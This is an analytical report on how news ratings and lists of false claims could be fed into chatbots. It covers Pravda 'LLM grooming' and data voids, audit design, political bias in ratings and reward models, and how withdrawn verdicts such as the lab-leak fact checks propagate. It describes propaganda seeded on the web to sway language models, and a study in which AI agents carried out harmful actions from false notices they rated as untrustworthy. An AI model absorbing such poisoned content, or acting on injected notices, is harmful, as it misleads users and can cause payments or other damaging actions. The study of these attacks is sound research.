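NewsGuard's most widely cited audit, from March 2025, found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard saw this as a sign of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with text to influence language models. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation against a simpler one, data voids. These are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot that searches for them finds mostly unreliable pages.

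Researchers in Manchester and Bern gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented the false claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would cite Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts. Instead, the citations came from narrow prompts. Five of NewsGuard's prompts accounted for 14 citations, and five that the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories accounted for 20. They concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had little else to cite. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers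 as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

NewsGuard generally responds to such studies by saying that later tests give different results because debunks have appeared in the meantime. This could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%, since Alyukov and colleagues ran their test in late April, weeks after NewsGuard had publicized the claims. But it also supports their explanation, because if chatbots improve once reliable pages exist, the lack of such pages was much of the problem.

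The study is good evidence that Pravda had not broadly influenced chatbots' answers. It is weaker evidence against grooming itself, because propagandists would succeed most where nobody else had written anything. Sadeghi likewise describes Russian networks exploiting data voids. The sample was also small, since the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts on a single day.

The two runtime filters have different effects in a data void. Excluding low-rated sites may leave the model with no pages, in which case it should say that it found no reliable reports. Matching the claim to a listing gives the model a page it would otherwise lack. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after Full Fact published its articles on them, so publishing a debunk on the web is not always enough. A guardrail delivers the debunk directly,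 but only for claims that a rater has already investigated.

### Licensing the answers to the audit

NewsGuard draws its audit questions from the same list of false claims that it sells to developers. If a developer licensed the list and adjusted a guardrail until the audit score improved, the higher score would not be good evidence that the model handles false claims outside the list any better.

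Suppose a chatbot repeats 30% of the false stories that users ask about, and 40% of those stories are on the list. A guardrail cuts the rate for listed stories to 2% and does nothing for the others. The audit, which uses only listed stories, would show a fall from 30% to 2%. For users, the rate would fall from 30% to 18.8% (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30%), which is less than half the improvement shown in the audit.

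The audit would also reward agreement with the rater's mistakes. If 3 listings in 100 were wrong, a chatbot that always told the truth would appear to spread misinformation 3% of the time, while one that repeated every debunk would appear to spread none. Tuning the truthful chatbot to improve its audit score would push it toward those three errors.

There is no sign that NewsGuard grades its customers leniently. Microsoft had licensed NewsGuard's data for years, yet Copilot scored around the average in August 2025. Either the contract had already ended, or the data did not help Copilot much. A developer can check whether a guardrail works beyond the list by testing it on claims from a different rater and on true claims. The questions in the Stanford HAI test came from BBC articles and had true answers, so a chatbot could not pass by rejecting everything. Four leading models answered 88% to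 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of those containing a small false detail.

### What a warning costs

A developer might skip matching and just warn the model to be suspicious. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how such a warning affects AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments. They tested false notices sent to the agents, not news claims.

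The researchers wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organization. Each model first rated how credible a notice was. A user then asked it to act on the notice, using simulated tools. In some runs, the model also received a short general warning beforehand:

| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, warning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, warning |
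|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. It prevented three quarters of Gemini's harmful actions but also almost half of its legitimate ones. If 50 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 11 harmful actions and about 390 legitimate ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if each harmful action emptied a bank account, but probably not if each only put a wrong time in a calendar.

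Longer messages with examples of misleading text and refutations did no better than the short warning. But those examples were about other notices, whereas a matched debunk addresses the claim in question. A guardrail that warns only after a match should also do less harm, because most legitimate requests would get no warning. Each mistaken match would bring back some of that harm.

Kanaan and colleagues also found that models often acted on notices they did not trust. Without a warning, the five models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests in notices they had rated 3 or lower on a seven-point scale. An agent might likewise correctly repeat that a claim has been debunked and then act as though it were true. A developer who gives an agent a list of false claims would therefore have to check its actions as well as its answers.

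## Are the ratings politically biased, and does the bias reach the model?

A model trained on a rating organization's verdicts may pick up any political bias in them. Conservative critics in the United States accuse NewsGuard of favoring the left and expect any model that relies on its ratings to do the same.

### The charge

In June 2026, the Washington Free Beacon compared NewsGuard's scores for conservative American outlets with its scores for Chinese state media:

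| Outlet | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Washington Free Beacon | 80 |
| The Daily Wire | 49.5 |
| China Daily (Chinese state) | 44.5 |
| China Global Television Network (Chinese state) | 44.5 |
| One America News Network | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 |
| The Federalist | 17.5 |

The Free Beacon also found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while 6 gave to Republicans. Critics argue that NewsGuard's criteria let such sympathies affect the ratings, because analysts must make judgments such as whether a news story uses "opinionated language". One claim that counted against Newsmax came from a public safety consultant interviewed about the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis. The consultant concluded from video that Good had been driving straight at an immigration agent, which contradicted analyses by the Washington Post and the New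 York Times. A critic can fairly ask whether the consultant's claim was a clear falsehood or one reading of disputed footage.

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, reported that NewsGuard scored liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones (Vazquez, 2023, *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*). The right-leaning group averaged 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. The center also complained that USA Today kept a perfect score after one of its reporters fabricated sources.

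### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard's Skibinski accused the Free Beacon of "cherry-picking". Fox News and the New York Post, both conservative, score well above China Daily, and Fox News scores 20 points above its left-leaning rival MSNBC. In 2022, NewsGuard lowered the scores of both channels' websites below 60 for the first time. Press Gazette reported that MSNBC failed the same credibility criteria as Fox, plus one for not naming the people in charge.

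NewsGuard describes its criteria as apolitical and says any outlet can meet them. In a reply to a federal regulator, NewsGuard (2024) wrote that Newsmax could raise its score by improving its journalistic practices, as many conservative and liberal sites had done. In *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard*, ConWebWatch objected that an earlier article by Vazquez had not disputed any specific finding. ConWebWatch is a partisan critic of the Media Research Center, but its objection is reasonable, because the easiest way to discredit a rating is to show that a particular finding is wrong.

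The comparison with China Daily is weak evidence of a bias against conservatives. China Daily scores 24.5 points higher than Newsmax, but 22 of those points come from the criterion on repeatedly publishing false content, which China Daily passes and Newsmax fails. If China Daily failed it too, its score would be 22.5, compared with 20 for Newsmax. NewsGuard's demand for clear evidence favors outlets in closed countries over American ones, regardless of the American outlets' politics.

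The donations are a reason to check the ratings, especially since NewsGuard's co-CEOs review every one, but don't show that any rating is wrong. The count also includes advisers, who may have no role in the ratings.

Exceptions such as Fox News and MSNBC show that NewsGuard doesn't mark down every conservative outlet, but its ratings could still be biased by a few points on average, or on some criteria more than others. The Free Beacon lost 12.5 points for publishing conservative content without disclosing a conservative perspective, and MSNBC failed the same criterion for not disclosing a liberal one. To apply this rule, analysts have to recognize an outlet's perspective. If most of them shared it, they might mistake the outlet's coverage for neutral reporting and see nothing to disclose.

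### Why a gap in average scores settles little

A gap between left and right can come from biased raters, from real differences in accuracy, or from the choice of which claims to check. In this invented example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet each publish 100 claims, and all three causes produce the same record:

| Cause | False claims published (left, right) | What the raters do | Claims recorded as false (left, right) |
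|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 4, 12 | Check half of each outlet's claims | 2, 6 |
| Uneven checking | 8, 8 | Check a quarter of the left outlet's claims and three quarters of the right outlet's | 2, 6 |
| Biased verdicts | 4, 4 | Check half of each outlet's claims, but wrongly call four true ones from the right outlet false | 2, 6 |

Anyone who sees only the last column can't tell which cause is responsible. An average also depends on which outlets the critic includes, since a sample with Fox News and the New York Post will have a higher right-wing average than one with Newsmax and The Federalist.

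Researchers can test for biased verdicts by having people with different politics judge the same material. Testing for uneven checking is harder, because they would have to check a random sample of each outlet's claims.

### Ratings by politically balanced groups

The best-known test of the first kind is *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), published in Nature in October 2024. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues investigated why Twitter suspended more conservatives than liberals. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

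The researchers then examined what these users had shared before the election. They chose 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of the mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news categories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because critics could dismiss those ratings as liberal, the researchers also used ratings from 970 laypeople, balanced between Republicans and Democrats.

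Under both sets of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It still shared far more of them when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. The lay raters gave relatively high ratings to the conservative New York Post and Daily Mail, as well as to the New York Times and ABC News, and gave their lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and included data from 16 countries.

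This is strong evidence that liberal raters did not create the difference in what the two groups shared, because Republican raters had no partisan reason to produce it. It is much weaker evidence about whether NewsGuard is biased, because the study compared Twitter users rather than newspapers. The users could have differed this much even if every conservative newspaper were as accurate as its liberal rival. Laypeople also rated how much they trusted each site, without checking its articles, so they may have given some honest sites low ratings because they were unfamiliar.

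Mosleh and colleagues cautioned that people who post about politics are not typical of the public, that the pattern might differ in other periods, and that Twitter could still have been biased. Reason, a libertarian magazine, accepted that the study complicated the Republican complaint but thought the timing mattered, because Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share false stories about a stolen election in 2020, and Democrats may have shared more dubious stories about why Hillary Clinton lost in 2016.

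Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined Community Notes verdicts on individual posts. In this program, users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to misleading posts and other users vote on them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of 19,569 notes that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

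That ratio arises because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to pass (10.4% against 6.8%). The higher pass rate is evidence against uneven checking as the reason for the extra notes. If more of the people writing notes were Democrats looking for Republican errors, weak partisan notes should have lowered the pass rate for notes on Republicans' posts. Posting volume doesn't explain the extra notes either, because Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394.

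The Community Notes data can't fully rule out uneven checking, since nobody knows how many false posts by Democrats never got a note. The gap also varied by subject. Republicans wrote 81.9% of the misleading posts on health but 63.7% of those on the economy, so a rating organization that checks many health claims will find a larger gap than one that checks mostly economic claims.

### Audits of news ratings

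In 2025, researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna and several universities carried out the most direct audit of NewsGuard, examining its ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. They checked by hand for sites NewsGuard had not rated in the United States, Britain and Germany. It had missed almost none with substantial traffic, and the ones it missed did not lean systematically to either side. The gap between conservative and liberal sites' ratings is therefore unlikely to come from NewsGuard choosing bad conservative sites and ignoring bad liberal ones.

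*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how complete and stable NewsGuard's ratings are, according to its abstract. The Complexity Science Hub's press release, *NewsGuard* (2025), goes further, saying the study found "no bias against conservative news outlets". The study found that left-leaning sources in Germany and Austria scored nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones, with a similar pattern in the United States. Jula Lühring, the first author, attributes the American gap to a large number of small right-wing sites without editorial standards or transparency. She may well be right, but editorial standards and transparency are NewsGuard's own criteria. As far as the press release and abstract show, nobody outside NewsGuard rated the outlets again, so the study is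 a better test of NewsGuard's coverage than of whether its judgments are sound.

Comparisons with other raters provide some of the missing evidence. In Lin and colleagues' data, where 1 is the best score, professional fact-checkers gave Newsmax 0.14 and Breitbart 0.18, but they scored two left-wing sites, Raw Story (0.10) and Common Dreams (0.03), even lower. Ad Fontes, which uses politically balanced panels, also rated Newsmax far below the New York Times (0.49 against 0.81). Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

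A developer deciding whether to import ratings also needs to know how the model would judge sources without them. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. Among outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, however, all three judged right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than left-leaning or centrist ones.

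These models rated conservative outlets more harshly than NewsGuard did, so giving them its ratings might have made their judgments of those outlets more favorable. The test used older models and only homepages, which contain little information about corrections or ownership. But it shows that even a slanted rating can be less slanted than a model's own judgment.

### How slanted verdicts would affect training

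A model trained on true/false labels learns to predict the rater's verdict, so it would also learn the effects of uneven checking. In the invented example, if the developer labels every unrecorded claim true, the model will learn to treat the right outlet's claims as three times as likely to be false as the other outlet's, although both publish the same number of falsehoods.

Nobody appears to have trained a model on NewsGuard's ratings of American outlets and then measured its political leanings. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers tried to keep politics out of the training data.

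### Reward models trained to prefer true statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to give true statements higher scores than false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions
- FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- about 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written

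They removed the political items they found and trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each dataset. They ran each of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset five times, with different splits of the data.

To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. One pair contained a left-leaning call for police reform to address systemic racism and a right-leaning call to give the police more support and power. A politically neutral reward model should give both sides about the same average score.

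In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. If each combination were a coin toss, left-leaning statements would score higher in at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. But the combinations were not independent, because they shared three base models and one set of political statements.

The lean varied a great deal by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression with a general left-right difference and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the gap on a topic:

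| Topic | Score for right-leaning statements minus score for left-leaning ones |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

The right-leaning side came out clearly ahead on the death penalty and barely ahead on taxation and healthcare.

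The researchers also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left, and again the larger ones leaned further, although the models also differed in their training data. They preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation but not on the death penalty.

### What could explain the lean

The reward models leaned left even without the political items that a keyword search had found in the training data, although political content was the most obvious explanation for the lean. The researchers read the matches from that search and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. Most of it was plainly factual, such as 35 SciQ questions about climate change. A second search with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little.

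The style of the statements could also have caused the political lean. If false statements in the training data and right-leaning statements in the test both used more negations, for example, a model could give right-leaning statements lower scores because of their wording. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of one to three words. On the AI-written facts, it leaned much as the larger models did, so style probably explains that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to theirs, so simple word patterns are an unlikely explanation there. But the classifier would miss subtler features, such as a confident or constructive tone.

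The test statements could have had such features because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them. When the researchers had a small Google model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 may simply have been better at writing left-leaning arguments.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) uses the experiment to argue that training for honesty must push models to the left, because honest models follow the scientific evidence, and rejection of that evidence on climate and vaccines is more common on the far right. This is a good reason to expect a truthful model to correct one side more often on those subjects, but it does not explain how the results varied by topic. If the models had learned that the left is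 correct about science, the gaps should have been largest on climate change and healthcare. The largest gap was on labor unions, where the statements mostly express values. The gap on climate change was less than a third as large, and there was almost no gap on healthcare.

The lean may instead come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained two of them, one on each base, with the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored "Freedom". The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models and found that it persisted when they trained their own reward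 models. They measured broad values, not party politics, but a left-right lean could carry over in the same way.

There is some evidence that pretraining text leans left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in open training datasets. The stances in the data also correlated at 0.88 with those of models trained on that data. The correlation covers only eight policy issues and doesn't prove that the text caused the models' views.

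To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same base models to prefer something unrelated to truth, such as answers in alphabetical order. If those models also leaned left, training on truth would not be the cause. Fulay and colleagues did not determine whether training for truth produces more bias than training for other goals, or where the lean comes from.

The models tested were small and are now old, and no news rater made any of the four datasets. A list of false claims about current politics would contain far more partisan material than SciQ, so training on it could produce a larger lean, though the lean could also be smaller if the developer included enough true claims from both sides.

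### Later evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, but later studies have found a similar lean in finished chatbots. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) had popular models answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. The answers matched left-leaning parties more closely, especially for larger models, and changed with the language of the questions.

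How far left a model appears to lean depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analyzed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias often shifted with the wording of the prompts. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, exaggerated the bias of some models, such as GPT-3.5. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions still generally leaned further left than models without that tuning.

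A model's answers can also change depending on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average scores on the Political Compass Test ranged from −1.23 to −0.42, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). When the supposed asker was a conservative Republican, the models moved to the right, and those that had leaned furthest left moved most. A developer testing whether a list of false claims had shifted a model's politics would therefore have to vary the supposed asker, or it might mistake answers tailored to the asker for a change in the model's views.

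*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) shows that a model's bias can depend on the details of its training. The study tested whether models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. It used claims that PolitiFact had already rated and changed only the poster's profile. Tülu-3, an openly published training recipe, made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly more suspicious of workers such as line cooks than of professionals such as accountants, while Meta's own training of the same base model did not have this effect. The effect was under one percentage point and concerned jobs rather than political party. Both models started from the same pretraining, so the difference must have come from what the developers did afterward.

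AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none was more likely to judge a claim false because the poster had a lower-status job. All seven were more likely to do so if the profile said that two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. Six of the models raised their estimate that the claim was false by between 1.3 and 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For the seventh, GPT-4o, the researchers measured a rise in the probability of the answer "false". Taking the poster's record into account is sensible if the earlier ratings were fair. But if raters had checked one party's posts more closely than the other's, it would extend their bias to claims they had never examined, without any further training.

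## What happens when a listed claim is later revised?

Even a rater with no political bias will sometimes have to withdraw a verdict. The developer's response should depend on why the verdict changed.

### Four reasons for a revision

Sometimes the rater was wrong from the start. In 2021 NewsGuard wrote that none of the three people who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, an October 2020 statement against lockdowns, had published peer-reviewed COVID-19 research beforehand. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, had co-written a study in a leading medical journal in May 2020. Magness and Yang report in *Who Fact Checks the Fact Checkers* that a NewsGuard editor conceded the claim "will require a correction on our part". They wrote for the think tank where the three signed the declaration, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the study's publication date. After an error like this, a developer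 should reverse the label.

New evidence can also undermine a verdict that was reasonable when the rater made it. In March 2020, USA Today published a fact check on whether the coronavirus was man-made. According to Fox News, the paper changed the rating to "Partly False" in February 2021, citing "updated reporting". In the new headline, the paper still said that nobody had engineered the virus, but added that its origin was unclear. The example is rough because the updated reporting may reflect a change in expert opinion more than new facts.

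A claim's accuracy can also change because the world changes. In early April 2025, it was false that the US government's COVID-19 website blamed a laboratory leak. By April 18, covid.gov had stopped offering advice on vaccines and testing and redirected visitors to a page titled "Lab Leak", according to OPB (2025). No rater is known to have listed that claim, but a debunk written in early April would have been wrong by April 18, so a label for such a claim needs a date.

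Finally, some claims were unsettled all along. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that Senator Tom Cotton was repeating a "debunked" conspiracy theory about the virus. The Post later removed both terms, explaining in a correction that "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus" (quoted in Fox News' *Fact-checkers in 'embarrassing position' after lab leak theory about-face*). In such cases, the developer should delete the label or train the model to say that the question is open, because changing "false" to "true" would again treat the claim as settled.

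### What raters said about a laboratory origin in 2020

The phrase "lab leak" can cover several claims. A natural virus could have escaped from a Wuhan laboratory that was studying it, or scientists could have modified a virus that then escaped by accident. Some people went further and claimed that China built the virus as a weapon or released it on purpose. Evidence that the virus was not built as a weapon does little to rule out an accidental escape.

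The Daily Wire reports that on February 10, 2020, PolitiFact rated as false a claim by the website NaturalNews that scientists had engineered the coronavirus.

NewsGuard also challenged sites that suggested a simple leak. Magness and Yang report that NewsGuard health editor John Gregory asked a medical news site that February to correct or retract a headline saying the virus may have leaked from a Chinese laboratory. In March, Gregory told another site that there was no evidence of a leak and that the virus was 96% identical to a bat coronavirus. That similarity could not show whether the virus had leaked, because a bat virus collected by a laboratory would show it too.

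A scientific article published on March 17 concluded that the virus was not "a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus". PolitiFact relied on this article, and so did NewsGuard's *COVID-19 Myths*, which listed the bioweapon claim as false. A developer comparing the two raters would have found that they agreed, but both relied on the same article.

In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus was man-made. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, gave this claim PolitiFact's lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", because the virus's genetic structure supposedly ruled out manipulation. Funke added that a virus under study could still have escaped, but the rating did not include that exception. Facebook labeled the clip as false information.

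Facebook's software could apply one fact check to many posts by searching for copies. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Rosen (2020) reported warnings on about 40 million COVID-19 posts in March 2020, based on about 4,000 articles, an average of about 10,000 posts per article. On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook began removing posts that called the virus man-made.

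Kelly McBride, who runs an ethics center at Poynter, said many journalists had told her they disregarded the leak theory because Donald Trump promoted it (Poynter (2021)).

Some government analysts were much less certain. In May 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to natural emergence and to the accidental release of either a natural virus or a modified one. The analysts found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the means to modify and release such a virus, but did not conclude that it had done so. Their report stayed secret until June 2026, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. Fact-checkers could not have used it, but it shows that analysts with access to more information considered the question open.

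### What they withdrew in 2021

In September 2020, PolitiFact gave a "Pants on Fire" rating to the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It removed the fact check from its database on May 17, 2021, because more experts now disputed that manipulating the virus was impossible, and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". Facebook had been removing the claim for 107 days when it stopped on May 26.

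NewsGuard followed on June 17, after reviewing its labels for 246 websites that mentioned the virus's origins. It found that 225 labels correctly described the leak claim as unsubstantiated. The other 21 had misdescribed what a site said, called the leak a "conspiracy theory", or lumped it with the man-made claim. NewsGuard apologized and corrected all 21, according to its *Coronavirus Misinformation Tracking Center*. It added that it had never listed the leak as a myth, and that no site had received a failing rating solely for suggesting a leak. Magness and Yang objected that NewsGuard did not publish the full audit or a list of the corrections, so nobody outside the company could check them.

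That apology still described the claim of a man-made origin as false, a month after PolitiFact had withdrawn the same verdict. A developer importing both organizations' judgments that June would have received "in dispute" from PolitiFact and "false" from the other organization.

Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's former fact-checker, later admitted he had been "completely wrong" about a lab-leak fact check. Fox News reported that he argued the article was mainly about the bioweapon claim and that the headline was the problem. Like a headline, a true/false training label leaves out the article's qualifications.

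### Where the official assessments stand

The origin of the virus is still unknown, and official bodies disagree about which explanation is more likely. A US intelligence memo from January 2025 listed the CIA (with low confidence), the FBI and the Department of Energy as favoring a laboratory incident. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural origin. The memo called both explanations plausible, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. News reports said the CIA had changed its position without new intelligence.

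WHO's expert group reported on June 27, 2025, that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals to people (WHO, 2025). The group found deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported", according to Health Policy Watch. Its chair said a laboratory leak "could not be investigated or excluded", according to Terra Daily. Terra Daily also reported that one member had resigned that week and three had asked for their names to be removed from the report.

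The Trump administration presents the origin of COVID-19 as settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the "true origins" of the virus, but the fact check *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) rejected that certainty. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Its press release said that people now widely view research in Wuhan as the source of the pandemic (ODNI's *Press Releases 2026*). In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) found no document in the release that identified a US-funded virus as the ancestor of the pandemic virus.

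Much of the missing evidence is in China, which has not given WHO hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Some American records also remain secret. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reported in November that a retired officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more of them. If a developer changed its label from "false" to "true" to match the White House's position, it would again teach the model a certainty that the evidence does not support.

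### The laptop story and the Free Beacon entry

The story of Hunter Biden's laptop also combined several claims. In October 2020, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Biden, whose father was running for president, had reportedly left at a repair shop. More than 50 former intelligence officials wrote that the story had the hallmarks of a Russian operation, but acknowledged that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The Washington Free Beacon recalled in 2026 that NewsGuard's co-founder Brill had suggested the story was a "hoax".

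The laptop was authentic, and federal prosecutors used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. No public evidence has shown that Russia was behind the story. But the laptop's authenticity does not prove that every file in the circulated copies is genuine, or that the Post's allegations about Joe Biden are true. A rater would need to list each of these claims separately.

In 2026 NewsGuard made a smaller correction, to its entry on the Free Beacon. NewsGuard had written that the site "has occasionally published false or egregiously misleading information", and gave one example, an August 2024 article about Vot-ER, a nonprofit that helps doctors register patients to vote. The article said that Vot-ER had partnered with Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, to put questions about voter registration into patients' charts. NewsGuard called this false, traced it to an April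 Fools' Day post by Epic, and quoted an Epic spokesman who said the software "does not collect voter registration information".

The Free Beacon said it could find no such post. It showed NewsGuard a page on which Vot-ER's parent organization described voter registration information as "seamlessly integrated" into a summary that patients receive after a visit. A second page advertised a workshop on Epic's "Voter Registration Build". NewsGuard's Skibinski agreed to remove the example because the Free Beacon had raised "enough legitimate questions", but did not concede a factual error. Skibinski said NewsGuard had seen no evidence that Epic had added a feature for recording whether patients were registered, and that the example had not affected the site's score.

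The webpages are good evidence that the article had a basis in fact, so NewsGuard should not have called it a false claim based on a joke. They do not show exactly what the software did, because giving patients information about registering is different from asking whether they are registered. The Free Beacon says the verdict was wrong from the start, while Skibinski, in reply, treats the matter as unsettled. Both accounts come from the Free Beacon's own article.

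### How often do raters reverse a verdict?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often fact-checkers or rating organizations reverse their verdicts. The closest figure comes from NewsGuard's own review, which corrected 21 of 246 labels, or 8.5%. But that review covered a single topic on which expert opinion had shifted, and it counted badly worded descriptions of websites rather than overturned listings. The rate could be much lower across all listings, or higher on other disputed topics.

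NewsGuard's published account of its false-claim process includes no step for withdrawing an entry. NewsGuard may well withdraw entries anyway, but a developer would need to know how withdrawals appear in the data feed, because an entry that simply disappears is easy to miss.

A reversal rate would not be an error rate either, because a rater that never rechecked its work would have no reversals. For a better estimate, outside researchers could recheck a random sample of old listings. If the true error rate were 2%, they would need about 750 listings to estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence:

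n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753.

### How a correction reaches a model

A developer can remove a withdrawn listing from a guardrail within a day, but has to retrain a fine-tuned model to correct it. If the verdict reached the model through a reward model, the developer has to correct the grades, retrain the reward model, and then use it to retrain the main model.

A developer can restore text that a pretraining filter removed only by doing more pretraining. Even then, correcting a claim may not bring the text back, because filters based on source ratings use a site's overall score. NewsGuard said that no site had failed solely over the lab leak, so the 21 corrections probably would not have restored any site to the training data.

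Old verdicts also remain on the web. PolitiFact kept the full text of its withdrawn fact check online under an editor's note. This is good practice for human readers, but for a model trained on that page, the training text would contain one paragraph of retraction followed by a long argument for the old verdict. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, notices at the top of a document did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims in it.

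The delays are easy to compare with an invented example. Suppose a rater overturns 40 of its 2,000 listings, spread evenly over a year. The average number of overturned verdicts still in force is

overturned verdicts per year × average delay in years.

If the developer refreshes the model every six months, a correction takes three months on average to reach it. With 40 verdicts overturned a year, the model therefore still reflects about 10 of them on average (40 per year × 0.25 years). The number rises from zero just after a refresh to 20 just before the next.

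| Cause of delay | Average delay | Verdicts affected at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail applies corrections one day late | 1 day | About 0.1 |
| Developer refreshes the model every six months | 3 months | 10 |
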